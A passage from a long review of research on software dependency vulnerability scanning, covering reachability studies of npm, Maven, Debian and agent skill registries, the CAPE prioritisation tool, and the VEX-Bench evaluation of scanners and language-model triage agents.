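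Other choices move the 68.28% figure in the opposite direction. The researchers started the longer chains from direct dependents that call the vulnerable function, which seems to have removed most lodash users from the comparison. They list 166,554 flagged versions for lodash, fewer than half of its direct dependents. The 37,220 versions they found to be affected are 22% of the flagged versions but less than 10% of the direct dependents alone.

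The affected packages also include the flawed package itself. For a flaw in the npm package openssl, two of 58 versions count as affected, and those two are the vulnerable versions of openssl. Both choices make the share of false alarms look smaller. It is therefore hard to say whether 68.28% is too high or too low, but the figure is not a precise estimate of what a scanner's users would see.

### Compiled programs on Linux

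Many packages, including some that agents use, rely on compiled C and C++ libraries. In *Supply Chain Reaction*, Patel, Snit and Polychronakis (2025) measured reachability for such code in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. They analysed 24,076 compiled files from 6,632 packages. Of these files, 15,827 were programs and the rest were shared libraries, which several programs can use at once.

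Compiled programs often call a function through a pointer, a stored memory address, and a tool may be unable to tell which function the address belongs to. The researchers designed their tool, VPChecker, to assume that such a call could reach any function in the same file whose address the program stores. This adds many false paths but makes the tool unlikely to miss a real one.

The researchers also had to find the vulnerable functions themselves. Of 2,180 CVEs reported since 2022 in packages that ship libraries, 1,116 had no link to a fix. After further exclusions, 510 remained. For each one, they treated every function the fix changed as vulnerable.

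VPChecker reduced the number of files flagged per CVE by an average of 28%, and the number of CVEs per file by 30%. It removed at least 50% of the CVEs for about half of the files, and none for 17.5%. For 5,221 files, the only vulnerable dependency was libc, the basic C library that almost every program uses, and those files could reach three of its seven flaws.

The reductions are much smaller than the 68% for npm, but the two studies had different starting points. Patel and colleagues used a baseline that already recorded which library files each program links to. Unlike a plain package scan, it had removed some irrelevant alerts before VPChecker ran. They also accepted false paths that VulTracer would leave out, and they describe their reductions as lower bounds.

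To test how much the caution affected the results, they used a compiler, which has access to the source code, to build more precise graphs for the nine libraries with the most CVEs. The same CVEs were reachable in these graphs. In libcrypto, a cryptography library, the number of public functions leading to a vulnerable one fell only from 2,675 to 2,661.

Graphs with missing calls did far worse. Patel and colleagues repeated the test with Angr, a popular analysis tool that doesn't resolve calls through pointers. Its graph reached 93 of the 122 CVEs that the cautious and precise graphs had found, so it would have wrongly marked about a quarter of them as unreachable. One missed flaw was in a libcrypto function whose direct caller is listed in a table of pointers, so Angr's graph had no edge leading to that caller. The npm results also need to be read with care, since VulTracer misses calls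 that programs look up while they run.

VPChecker is also limited when programs load plugins at run time. It found 1,153 files that can do so, and for these it reports every CVE in the package's other libraries, as an ordinary scanner would.

### Package matching over ten years

Bittugondanahalli Indra Kumar, Sampaio and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Impact of Vulnerable Dependencies on Open-Source Software*, studied how dependency flaws change over time in 1,042 popular GitHub projects. The projects covered seven languages and had 49,055 releases from 2013 to 2023. Their tool, VODA, tried to generate an SBOM for each release and check the listed packages against a vulnerability database. It succeeded for 34,990 releases from 841 projects.

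They found that most vulnerable dependencies were transitive, especially in Java. Go projects had a larger share of direct dependencies, and more of the vulnerable packages in Go and PHP were direct dependencies. Critical flaws stayed in a project for more than a year on average before its developers fixed them.

VODA only matches packages and versions, so the study can't show how many of these flaws the projects could reach. A critical flaw that lasted a year may have been in code that the project never called, in which case the delay did little harm. The data ends in 2023, and Bittugondanahalli Indra Kumar and colleagues first published the study at a 2024 conference, so the results are older than the December 2025 date suggests. Rust and Go accounted for 90% of the releases with an SBOM, so the overall figures are weak evidence about Python or JavaScript, the main languages of agent software.

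Together with the npm results, though, the study suggests why scanners flag so many unreachable flaws. Most flaws that package matching finds are in transitive dependencies, where the chain of calls can break at more points.

### The low figures for Java

People discussing reachability often repeat the claim that fewer than 1% of Java packages are affected by flaws in their dependencies. The claim comes from *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023), which analysed about three million package versions released on Maven between September 2021 and September 2022.

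Package matching flagged about 1.1 million of the three million versions. The researchers found a path to a vulnerable function in roughly 14,000, which is 1.2% of the flagged versions and about 0.5% of all versions. The "less than 1%" figure is a share of all versions, including those that never had an alert, so 1.2% is the figure comparable with npm's share of affected packages.

As in npm, the result varied by library. A flaw in netty, a networking library, produced alerts for 142,177 versions, of which 90 reached the vulnerable code. A flaw in dom4j, which reads XML files, produced alerts for a third as many versions, but 1,438 of them reached the vulnerable code. Ranking flaws by the number of packages they appear in would have wrongly put the netty flaw first.

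Mir and colleagues also found that direct dependencies accounted for 31% of the versions that package matching flagged, but for just over half of those with a real path to the vulnerable code. An analysis that stopped at the third level of dependencies found 94% of the affected versions. The researchers estimated that this limit could make the analysis of large applications about six times faster, but they warned that the missed cases might be unacceptable for security work.

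It isn't clear why the Java rate is so low. The researchers treated every non-private function as an entry point and built their graphs cautiously, both of which should raise the number of packages counted as affected. But they identified vulnerable functions from the commits that fixed them, so if a fix was missing, the tool had no function to look for and would miss any path to it.

A second Maven study from the same year found a much higher figure. Wu, Yu and colleagues, in *Understanding the Threats of Upstream Vulnerabilities to Downstream Projects* (2023), examined 832 CVEs in 613 libraries and 29,952 projects that depended on them. On average, a vulnerable library affected 10.4% of its dependent projects. For 28 libraries, the figure was over 80%, often because projects could reach the flaw through a very common function, such as one that sets up an object.

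The 1.2% and 10.4% figures differ partly because the studies counted differently. Mir and colleagues pooled every flagged package version, including those with a flaw deep in their dependency tree. Wu and colleagues kept one version of each project and averaged across only the libraries that at least one project called. Neither figure is a general rate for Java, and both come from software that predates the current wave of AI agents.

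Other numbers from this research have changed meaning as people repeated them. Wu and colleagues found that at least one dependent project could reach the vulnerable functions in 25.7% of the libraries. Pu and colleagues cite 25.7% as the share of vulnerable functions that are reachable, but that share was 13.9% in the original study. The introduction to Wu and colleagues' paper on Java also includes the common figure that 73.3% of projects with vulnerable dependencies are safe. That figure comes from an earlier study in which researchers inspected about 60 JavaScript projects by hand.

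### From registries to applications

Registries mostly contain libraries, and a library has no single way of running. In the npm count, a package is affected if its code calls the vulnerable function, even if no application uses that part of the package. In the small test on 12 applications, the researchers traced 75 dependency paths from a flawed package to an application, and only 11 affected the application. The Debian study comes closer to real use because it includes complete programs, but it doesn't consider how people configure them.

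A reachable flaw may not be exploitable. Wu and colleagues examined the conditions that a Java program must satisfy along each path to a flaw. About 18% of the paths had no conditions, while around 30% had more than ten.

The choice of CVEs limits the results further. The 27 npm flaws came from the most downloaded packages and from a list of the most dangerous types of weakness, with preference for severe and recent cases. They cover 25 of more than three million packages. All the function-level studies were also limited to flaws whose vulnerable function was known, which excludes those with poor public records. In Debian, this requirement removed more than half of the CVEs before the analysis began.

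None of the studies reports separate results for AI packages, and none traces function calls through PyPI, the main Python registry and the usual source of frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI. The npm results may not apply to Python, because in Podder and colleagues' scans the share of flagged flaws that were unreachable was nearly twice as high for TypeScript and JavaScript as for Python.

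## Scans of model repositories and agent applications

The registry studies mostly counted libraries unrelated to AI. Other researchers have scanned the code that developers publish alongside language models, finished agent applications, and the add-ons that people install to give agents new abilities.

### Vulnerable versions in model repositories

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models. They read the import statements and found 482 different packages, 94 of which come with Python itself. Snyk, a commercial vulnerability database, listed 890 flaws in these packages.

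The count of 890 includes flaws in any version of a package, even versions that none of the models use. Three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) account for 632 of these flaws. About 60% of the 482 packages appear in only one repository.

The repositories' version requirements are a better guide. Of the 33 repositories with a dependency file, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version. StarCoder, a model for writing code, required exactly tqdm 4.65.0 and transformers 4.28.1, and both versions have known flaws. Overall, 19.8% of exact version requirements and 28.5% of version ranges were vulnerable.

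Liu and colleagues counted a version range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. But package managers usually install the newest version a range allows, which may already contain the fix, so the figure for ranges probably overstates the problem. An exact requirement for a flawed version gives that version to everyone who installs from the file.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these counts measure only whether vulnerable code is present. For a few flaws, though, the projects probably do run that code. For example, a flaw in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, lets a crafted model file run an attacker's code when a program loads it, and these projects routinely load model files.

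Only nine of the 52 repositories (17.3%) had ever merged a pull request (a proposed code change) to deal with a vulnerability. These nine merged 100 such changes, 79 of which upgraded a package. Half of the upgrades came within 11 days of the fixed release, but this figure covers only the nine projects that responded, and the more popular of these made far more of the changes.

The researchers found these changes by searching for words such as "security" and "CVE", so they would have missed routine upgrades that happened to remove a flaw. Some of the repositories may hold finished research code that nobody maintains, so 17.3% is weak evidence about how companies maintain the models they run.

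### How CAPE ranks OpenClaw's alerts

Podder and colleagues' tool, CAPE (Context-Aware Prioritization Engine), goes beyond version matching by checking whether an application can reach a flagged package and whether the installed copy still contains the flawed code. It downloads the application's source code and installs its packages, with installation scripts switched off so they can't run malicious code. It then lists the installed packages with Syft and scans the list with Grype, an open-source dependency scanner.

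For OpenClaw, this produced 161 alerts, which went through seven stages:

1. **Remove duplicates.** Databases sometimes list one flaw under several identifiers, so CAPE merges alerts that share a CVE, package and version.
2. **Add public information.** CAPE looks up each flaw's EPSS score, KEV status and affected versions.
3. **Search for the flawed code.** CAPE finds the commit that fixed the flaw and checks whether the installed files contain the old lines or the new ones. In handlebars 4.7.8, a library for filling in text templates, it found an old line that the fix for CVE-2026-33937 had replaced.
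4. **Build a graph.** The graph of OpenClaw and its packages had 316,491 nodes, about half of them functions, and 1,587,771 edges.
5. **Search for a path.** Starting from the application's entry point, CAPE found a path to the flagged package for 147 alerts and none for the other 14.
6. **Measure centrality.** CAPE estimates how much of the application depends on the affected package or file, for example from the share of entry points that lead to it.
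7. **Classify the evidence.** CAPE confirmed unfixed code for 20 alerts. For 16 it found the affected files but not the flawed lines, and for 27 it found no affected files. It had no fix to compare for the other 98.

CAPE combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.318 for CVSS, 0.261 for reachability, 0.227 for code evidence and 0.193 for centrality. The handlebars flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, a path from the application and unfixed code, so it scored 0.959 and ranked first. If CAPE has no fix to compare, it divides the code evidence weight among the other factors.

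CAPE can lower a flaw's score under one rule and raise it under another. It found no path to fast-xml-parser, a library for reading XML files, so it cut the score of one of the library's flaws from 0.569 to 0.228. But the installed copy contained unfixed code, and CAPE gives every such alert a score of at least 0.8. The flaw ranked 17th, ahead of more than 100 alerts on packages that OpenClaw can reach.

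Podder and colleagues keep unreachable alerts on the list because static analysis can miss calls that a program looks up at run time. This precaution is sensible, but a team following the ranking would spend time on alerts that the same study counts as false positives. The scoring of code evidence is harder to defend, because unfixed code gets the full value of 1 and a file that already contains the fix still gets 0.8.

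The 22 alerts on esbuild variants that OpenClaw never installed came from GitHub's inventory, not CAPE's scan, so they are not among the 161 or part of the 43.3% of alerts that the study found unreachable. The maintainers of esbuild publish a separate package for each type of system, such as 64-bit Linux, and a computer needs only the one that matches it.

### What the 43.3% figure covers

CAPE counts an alert as reachable if there is a path to the flagged package. It doesn't check for a path to the vulnerable function, so the invoice agent's netcall alert would count as reachable. The 43.3% figure is therefore closer to an import-level result than a function-level one.

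The search can also wrongly mark packages as reachable or unreachable. It follows links from the project's manifest, so it may count a package as reachable if the project lists it but never imports it. CAPE also drops any import it can't match to a package or file, which can make a package in use look unreachable. Podder and colleagues don't report checking these results by hand or by running the applications, so it is hard to tell which error is more common.

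The abstract describes all 30 projects as agentic applications, but several are not agents. Ansible configures servers, sentry-python reports errors from Python programs, diffusers generates images, and CVE Lite CLI is a dependency scanner. ESLint, which checks JavaScript code, isn't one of the 30. The paper uses it only as an example of how package inventories can differ.

Ten of the projects are clearly agents or frameworks for building them:

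| Project | Alerts | No path to the package |
|---|---|---|
| browser-use | 35 | 0% |
| OpenClaw | 161 | 8.7% |
| aider | 77 | 10.4% |
| open-interpreter | 114 | 11.4% |
| RA.Aid | 173 | 34.7% |
| AgentGPT | 193 | 40.4% |
| autogen | 356 | 53.4% |
| OpenHands | 165 | 58.8% |
| gpt-pilot | 16 | 68.8% |
| kimi-code | 186 | 74.2% |
| All ten | 1,476 | 41% |

The combined rate for these ten is close to the overall 43.3%, so the other projects don't distort the average much. But the average is a poor guide to any one agent, because on this test a reviewer could dismiss none of browser-use's alerts and about three-quarters of kimi-code's.

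Podder and colleagues write in the abstract that "a significant majority" of the alerts are not reachable and exploitable, which seems to contradict the 43.3%. They most likely mean alerts that fail at least one of the two conditions. Their percentages for each project imply that CAPE confirmed unfixed code for about 586 of the 6,138 alerts (9.5%), and some of those had no path from the application. More than 90% of the alerts were therefore not both reachable and confirmed.

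The other 90% aren't necessarily harmless. For about 56% of all alerts, CAPE had no fix to compare with the installed code, so it couldn't tell whether the flaw was there. Of the 696 alerts for CVE Lite CLI, 166 had a path to the package and about 430 had no fix for CAPE to check, yet Podder and colleagues say that a developer who examined them all would find none relevant.

### The ranking test

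Podder and colleagues also tested whether CAPE puts the most important alerts first. They ranked each project's alerts by CAPE's score, by CVSS, by EPSS, and by KEV status followed by CVSS, then recorded the position of the first "confirmed-exploitable" flaw in each ranking.

Across 29 projects, this position averaged 3.4 for CAPE (median 1), 16.9 for CVSS (median 7) and about 16 for EPSS. The KEV ranking gave the same positions as CVSS in every project, probably because few of the flaws were on the KEV list. CAPE did better than all the other methods in 19 projects, tied for first in seven and lost in three.

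A few projects account for much of the gap in the averages. CVSS ranked the first such flaw 150th in kimi-code, 77th in langflow and 66th in n8n, and those three ranks make up 60% of the sum of its ranks across the 29 projects. The medians better show what a typical project would gain. Podder and colleagues also cite an 86% reduction in mean rank in their conclusion, but that figure covers only the 19 projects that CAPE won outright. The reduction across all 29 is about 80%.

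The researchers called a flaw "confirmed exploitable" if CAPE found unfixed lines in the installed files and a path to the package. The label is misleading because they didn't run any exploits or check whether an attacker could supply the necessary input. In two of the three projects that CAPE lost, AgentGPT and aimap, they say the flaw had no path from the application, so it didn't meet even this definition.

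The test is also partly circular because CAPE's score rewards reachability and unfixed code, the same two properties the researchers used to decide which alerts were important. CVSS and EPSS use neither, so CAPE had a built-in advantage. Podder and colleagues acknowledge this risk and left severity and centrality out of their definition of importance to reduce it. But they chose the minimum score of 0.8 and the centrality formula based on what worked best on the same 30 projects, without testing them on a separate set.

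The results for CVSS are more informative than those for CAPE. Given one relevant and one irrelevant alert picked at random, CVSS ranked the relevant one higher 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and EPSS did so 58% of the time. Relevance here still depends on CAPE's own evidence, but severity seems almost unrelated to whether an application contains flawed code and loads the package around it.

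### Why Python projects had fewer unreachable alerts

Podder and colleagues attribute the higher unreachable share in TypeScript and JavaScript (53.0%, compared with 27.4% in Python) to the tools that JavaScript projects install to build, test and check code. The finished application doesn't import these tools, but the scanner still reports their flaws. By default, npm installs the packages a project lists for development, while Python's pip installs only those the project needs to run.

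An earlier study, *Not All Dependencies are Equal* (2022), supports this explanation. It reports that 98.1% of the vulnerable dependencies that npm audit found in a sample of JavaScript projects were for development only. Developers can tell npm to leave these out of the results, but this works only if the packages are labeled correctly. *A Longitudinal Study of Dependency Reclassifications in JavaScript Projects* (2026) found that developers sometimes list development tools as production packages, and often correct the mistake only after extended use. Flaws in development tools can still matter, since an attacker may target the developer's computer or the system that builds the application.

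One project also raises the JavaScript figure. CVE Lite CLI has 696 alerts, of which 530 (76.1%) are unreachable, the highest rate in the study. According to OWASP's *CVE Lite CLI* page, the tool needs only four packages to run, so many of the alerts may come from other parts of the repository, such as the documentation website, which has its own packages. Without this project, the unreachable share falls to about 48% for TypeScript and JavaScript and about 39% overall. That leaves a gap of about 20 points between JavaScript and Python.

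Python projects can carry a considerable amount of unused code. *PyTrim* (2025) describes softlayer-python, whose developers stopped using the prettytable package but left it in four configuration files. In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022), researchers removed unneeded files from machine-learning containers, which bundle an application with everything it needs to run. This eliminated 66% to 99% of the CVEs in each container, most of which came from general-purpose packages.

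The container study probably found so much more because it covered more software. CAPE scanned only the packages that Python's or JavaScript's package manager installed, so it would have missed unused system software in a container. The Python rate might be much higher for a company that scans the whole container before releasing an agent.

A project's programming language is also a poor predictor of its unreachable share, which was 8.7% for OpenClaw, written in TypeScript, and 68.8% for gpt-pilot, written in Python.

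### Packages inside agent skills

Agents also get code from skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task, such as booking travel. The agent reads the instructions and runs the scripts on the user's machine. A skill can have its own dependencies, which a scan of the agent host's lock file would not normally include.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scanned all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry. Most skills list no dependencies in a form a scanner can read. Of the 3,128 skills whose package versions the scanner could determine, 1,555 (49.6%) depended on a version with a known CVE.

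The researchers then reviewed the flagged skills by hand. In 627, the code imported a vulnerable package while running. Input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47, or 3.0% of the 1,555. This last test is stricter than ordinary function-level reachability, which requires only a call to the function.

Even these 47 cases were mostly minor or depended on special conditions. Fifteen involved a flaw in requests, a Python library for web requests, that can leak login details only if the user keeps them in a .netrc file. Only five skills had a type of flaw the researchers considered relevant to agents, such as one that lets an attacker run code. The researchers also tried to exploit 14 flagged dependencies in an isolated test environment, and none of the attempts succeeded. Fourteen dependencies are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with the manual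 review.

The skills study also gives one reason why Python software can have many irrelevant alerts. The `pip freeze` command lists every package installed in an environment, whether or not a project uses it. Five authors had published such lists with their skills, and the lists accounted for 85.8% of the vulnerable Python requirements that specified an exact version. One author had copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. A scanner would raise the same alerts for all 40, even if none of them used the packages.

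Of the vulnerable skills, 78.3% had at least one CVE that was already public when they were published, or 57.1% counting only package versions that the authors had pinned themselves. Six months later, 55% of the vulnerable skills had received an update, but the authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of the cases that the researchers could check. Because so few of the flaws are reachable, this neglect may have done little harm so far, but if one turns out to be reachable, the authors are unlikely to fix it quickly.

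Skills can also depend on other skills, which bring in their own packages. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces these links through metadata, scripts and plain-language instructions. Applied to 1.43 million skills, it found that 71.87% of npm packages and 73.33% of PyPI packages came in through another skill. Checking only a skill's own files would miss them.

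The exact shares are uncertain because nearly 59% of the skills have the same name as at least one other skill, so it is hard to tell which one an instruction refers to. The tool uses repository addresses and file paths to tell them apart where it can. Its graph also records dependencies rather than function calls, so it can't show how many of the inherited packages an agent would run. But the graph suggests that Li and colleagues' scan, which relied on each skill's own dependency files, missed many packages and perhaps some reachable flaws.

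## Alerts checked by experts, and tools graded against them

CAPE's ranking evaluation used the tool's own evidence to decide which alerts mattered. A fairer evaluation needs experts to read the code and judge each alert, so that researchers can compare the tools' results with the experts' judgments. This takes a long time, and most hand-checked collections are small. The experts' judgments also depend on which of the five tests they apply.

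### Early reviews at SAP

Around 2020, two groups of researchers studied the Java packages used at SAP, a large business software company. In *Identifying Challenges for OSS Vulnerability Scanners*, Dann, Plate and colleagues took the 20 outside packages used most in 7,024 projects that SAP had developed. They ran three scanners on all 723 versions in use and got 2,505 alerts.

For each alert, they checked whether the package contained the flawed code. If they could find the commit that fixed the flaw, they compared the compiled code in the package with the vulnerable version. They confirmed 859 alerts, or 34%. The other 66% were false alarms even by this test, which only checks whether the flawed code is present.

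One cause was imprecise naming. NVD's entry for a flaw in Spring, a Java framework, listed the whole framework, although only its spring-webmvc package contained the flaw. A scanner that relied on the entry could flag Spring's other packages too.

Scanners also missed real flaws, because developers often copy one library's code into another package. When Dann and colleagues merged several vulnerable packages into a single file, the share of flaws that OWASP Dependency-Check found fell from 92% to 17%, and GitHub's alerts flagged none.

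In *Vuln4Real*, Pashchenko, Plate and colleagues studied the 500 open-source Java libraries that SAP used most, in 25,767 versions, to see whether flawed packages ship with the finished product. Excluding packages needed only for building and testing removed the alerts on 27% of the vulnerable direct dependencies and 21% of the vulnerable transitive ones. The researchers also treated packages that one project maintains together as a single unit. Counted this way, developers could fix 80% of the vulnerable dependencies by updating their direct dependencies, compared with 37% under earlier methods.

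Neither group checked whether an application called the vulnerable function. Some recent evaluations don't check this either. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) grades scanners on whether they match a package version to the flaws that the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database lists for it.

### Sixteen open-source projects

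Zhou and colleagues looked at how projects use their packages. They collected 2,414 repositories to study package lists, and the scanner Grype raised 5,615 alerts on 496 of them. Checking every alert by hand was impractical, so they chose 16 projects, four in each of four languages. For each language, they picked three projects with about the median number of alerts and one at random.

| Language | Alerts | Confirmed | False alarms |
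|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 27 | 2 | 92.6% |
| Python | 28 | 4 | 85.7% |
| PHP | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Ruby | 40 | 3 | 92.5% |
| All 16 projects | 113 | 9 | 92.0% |

All nine confirmed alerts came from four projects. Beets, a program for organising music, had four of the alerts. In the other 12 projects, every alert was a false alarm.

If an advisory named the vulnerable function, the researchers searched the project's code for it and followed the references. Otherwise, they read the code and decided for themselves. They defined a confirmed alert as one whose flawed code exists in the repository, but they also dismissed alerts because nobody could trigger the flaw. Their definition of a false alarm therefore falls between the function-level test and the exploitability test.

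The function-level filter cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine confirmed ones. Zhou and colleagues report a 61.9% reduction, although removing 71 of 113 alerts is closer to 63%. A team using the filter would still have to dismiss 33 of the remaining 42 alerts (78.6%) as false alarms.

The 92.0% figure depends on a small number of judgements. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often reviewers agreed, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some flaws or complicated attacks. If nine of the 104 dismissed alerts were real, the number of real alerts would double, and the share of false alarms would fall to 84%. Some passages of the paper still describe a sample of four repositories, although the results list 16.

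Go's vulnerability database lists the vulnerable functions, so the researchers could automate the check for that language. They took early 2025 releases of 12 well-known Go programs, which had 121 alerts. Go's build process leaves out code that a program can't use, so their tool searched the compiled programs for the vulnerable functions. This reduced the alerts to 31, a drop of 74.4%. The number fell from ten to one for Prometheus, a monitoring system, and from 12 to six for Caddy, a web server.

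The researchers don't report checking those 31 alerts by hand, so the Go result shows how many alerts the method removes, but not how many of the remaining ones are real. The researchers also ran the tool on the newest code of the same 12 programs and found one reachable flaw, which the developers then fixed.

### The 75 cases in VEX-Bench

Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-BENCH*, built a collection specifically for grading tools. The name comes from VEX statements, machine-readable declarations of whether a known flaw affects a product and why. The researchers, from Purdue University and the software company Red Hat, found their cases in four steps:

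1. They took the 100 GitHub repositories with the most stars among those with permissive open-source licences.
2. They collected pull requests from after 2021 that mentioned a CVE in the title or description.
3. They removed those that changed only tests or examples, named more than five CVEs, or left the project's dependency files unchanged.
4. Five people with experience in software engineering and security studied the remaining candidates, at about 30 minutes per case.

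All five first labelled the same 15 cases separately to align their standards. Their chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.667. They discussed their differences and then divided up the remaining 60 cases. At least one other person reviewed each label, and the reviewers confirmed 88.3% without changes, which works out to 53 of the 60.

So people with relevant experience, reading the same code, disagreed fairly often about whether and why a flaw mattered. The discussions probably made the final labels more reliable than the first ones. But a reviewer who has already seen a colleague's answer may be inclined to accept it, so two people working independently would probably agree less than 88.3% of the time.

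The collection has 30 cases in Go, 25 in Java and 20 in Python, from 35 projects. The researchers judged 22 of the 75 (29.3%) to be affected. In 38 cases (50.7%), the vulnerable code was present but the project couldn't reach it. The remaining 15 were unaffected for one of three other reasons:

- **The code is absent.** The flaw was in a module that Dubbo, a Java framework for connecting services, didn't install.
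- **A setting blocks it.** In Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs, a setting that is off by default controls the vulnerable feature.
- **The environment is wrong.** One flaw in a dependency of Presto, a database query engine, needs a type of system that the project doesn't support.

The labelling rules favoured "not affected". Annotators could call a project affected only if they identified a path to the vulnerable feature, so overlooking a path could lead them to label an affected project "not affected". They also judged each project by its source code and its documented or default settings. A company that had changed the Airflow setting could therefore be vulnerable even though the project was labelled "not affected".

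### Why the samples can't give a general rate

In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 92.0% of alerts were false alarms, and in VEX-Bench, 70.7% of cases were unaffected. Neither figure is an estimate for scanner alerts in general, because neither group drew its cases at random from all alerts.

Zhou and colleagues started with popular projects on community lists and mostly chose ones with a typical number of alerts, so projects with hundreds of alerts, such as some of the agents that CAPE scanned, were unlikely to be selected. The 113 alerts are also clustered. Ten are the activesupport alerts, so a single judgement about how one Ruby project uses that library decided nearly a tenth of the sample.

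Every VEX-Bench case starts with someone proposing a change because of a CVE, so the collection leaves out alerts that everyone ignored. This might raise the share of real problems, since people are more likely to write about a flaw that worries them, or lower it, if many of the proposals were routine upgrades. It's hard to tell which effect is stronger.

Neither sample includes JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages in which Podder and colleagues found the most unreachable alerts, and neither focuses on AI software. The samples are more useful for comparing tools on the same cases than for predicting how many of a team's alerts are false.

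### Scanners and reachability tools

Shi and colleagues first tested two ordinary scanners, OSV-Scanner and Trivy. They counted a project as flagged if the scanner reported the CVE in question. OSV-Scanner flagged 17 of the 22 affected projects and Trivy flagged 13, but most of their alerts were on unaffected projects (precision was 27.4% for OSV-Scanner and 26.0% for Trivy).

Flagging all 75 cases without looking would have given a precision of 29.3%, so an alert from either scanner was no better than a guess at which projects were affected. More worrying, Trivy missed nine affected projects. The researchers couldn't get results from it for three of the 75 cases, which could explain at most three of those misses.

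They also tested reachability tools, but only on the 30 Go cases, because these tools need Go's function records. Seven of the 30 projects were affected. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Method | Cases completed | Cases flagged | Flagged correctly | Affected cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner, package matching | 30 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| OSV-Scanner, reachability mode | 30 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
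| govulncheck | 19 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

Reachability mode removed eight alerts, seven correctly and one wrongly. Precision rose only from 24.1% to 28.6%, so a team would still have spent most of its time on false alarms.

Govulncheck must build a project before analysing it, and it completed only 19 of the 30 cases. Its published accuracy of 36.7% seems to include the 11 unfinished cases as errors. It was apparently right about 11 of the 19 it completed, and four of its five misses were probably in projects it couldn't build.

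Zhou and colleagues' tool removed about three-quarters of the alerts on Go programs, while OSV-Scanner's reachability mode removed just over a quarter. The two groups used different methods and projects, and both samples are small. The VEX-Bench cases may also be harder to clear, because developers had already considered each CVE worth mentioning.

Shi and colleagues report that in 70% of the reachability tools' false alarms, the experts considered the code unreachable. The tools had found paths that no input could follow, as in the example of the font name with a slash.

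### Language models as triagers

Shi and colleagues then gave the same 75 cases to agents built on nine language models. Each agent received a project's source code and a CVE number. It could run commands, read files and search the web, and it had ten minutes to decide whether the flaw affected the project and why. The researchers ran each agent three times and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Correct reason | Cost per case |
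|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 78.2% | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 76.4% | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.4% | 77.8% | 68.2% | 74.7% | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 74.6% | 68.2% | 76.0% | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.9% | 62.7% | 40.9% | 58.7% | $0.03 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but accuracy overstates how well tools do this task. Most cases are unaffected, so a program that always answered "not affected" would score 70.7% without finding any real problems.

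GPT-5.5's recall of 72.7% means that it found 16 of the 22 affected projects and missed six. Its precision of 88.7% means that it flagged about 18 projects in total, so two were false alarms. It correctly left the other 51 unaffected projects unflagged.

| | GPT-5.5 flagged it | GPT-5.5 did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Not affected | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| Total | 18 | 57 | 75 |

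The 16 and the 51 add up to 67 correct answers out of 75, which is the published 89.3%. A team that followed GPT-5.5's advice would have 18 cases to deal with, only two of them false alarms. But about one in ten of the cases it set aside, which nobody would look at again, would be a real vulnerability.

Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, found about 19 affected projects, missed three, and raised six false alarms. Many teams would reasonably prefer its results despite the slightly lower accuracy, since missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm. But the models differ by only about three affected projects, and the recall of both varied by several points between runs, so a different set of cases could easily change the ranking.

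The models' precision would also be lower for a team with a smaller share of real problems. Suppose a team has 1,000 alerts, of which 80 matter, about the same share as in Zhou and colleagues' sample. If the models' error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would find 58 of the 80 and raise about 35 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 88.7% to about 63%. Opus 4.6 would find 70 and raise about 104 false alarms, for a precision of about 40%. Using either model would still be much better than reading all 1,000 alerts.

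Models are also much cheaper than experts. At the annotators' pace of 30 minutes per case, reviewing the 161 alerts that CAPE found for OpenClaw would take about 80 hours. At the average costs in the table, it would cost about $174 with GPT-5.5, $96 with Opus 4.6 and $12 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A team could run a model several times on each alert, or run two models and have a person check the alerts where their results differ, for far less than a full manual review would cost. Shi and colleagues didn't test such combinations.

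The scores may not apply to agent software. For four representative models, the F1 score averaged 81.3% on Go and 71.3% on Python, the main language of agent frameworks. The researchers suggest that Go is easier because its package system is more orderly, while Python projects often specify their dependencies loosely. Project size had little effect on the strongest models' verdicts.

Shi and colleagues found little sign that models had memorized answers from public discussions of the cases, which could also raise their scores. Only three of the 75 pull requests discussed whether the flaw was exploitable, and none contained the annotators' label. When they asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 to complete the text of 19 of the requests, neither reproduced any of the text beyond what was in the prompt.

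### The reason for a verdict

All nine models were worse at explaining why a project was unaffected than at telling whether it was affected. GPT-5.5 got both the verdict and the reason right in 78.2% of cases, 11 points below its accuracy on the verdict alone. It was also the only model to score above 70% on macro-F1, which gives rare reasons as much weight as common ones.

The reason for a verdict shows how long it will last. If a package is absent, its flaw can't affect the project until someone installs the package. If only a setting prevents an attack, one configuration change can make the project vulnerable. This is the case for Formfill in the invoice agent, so a useful note on that alert would mention the dashboard setting.

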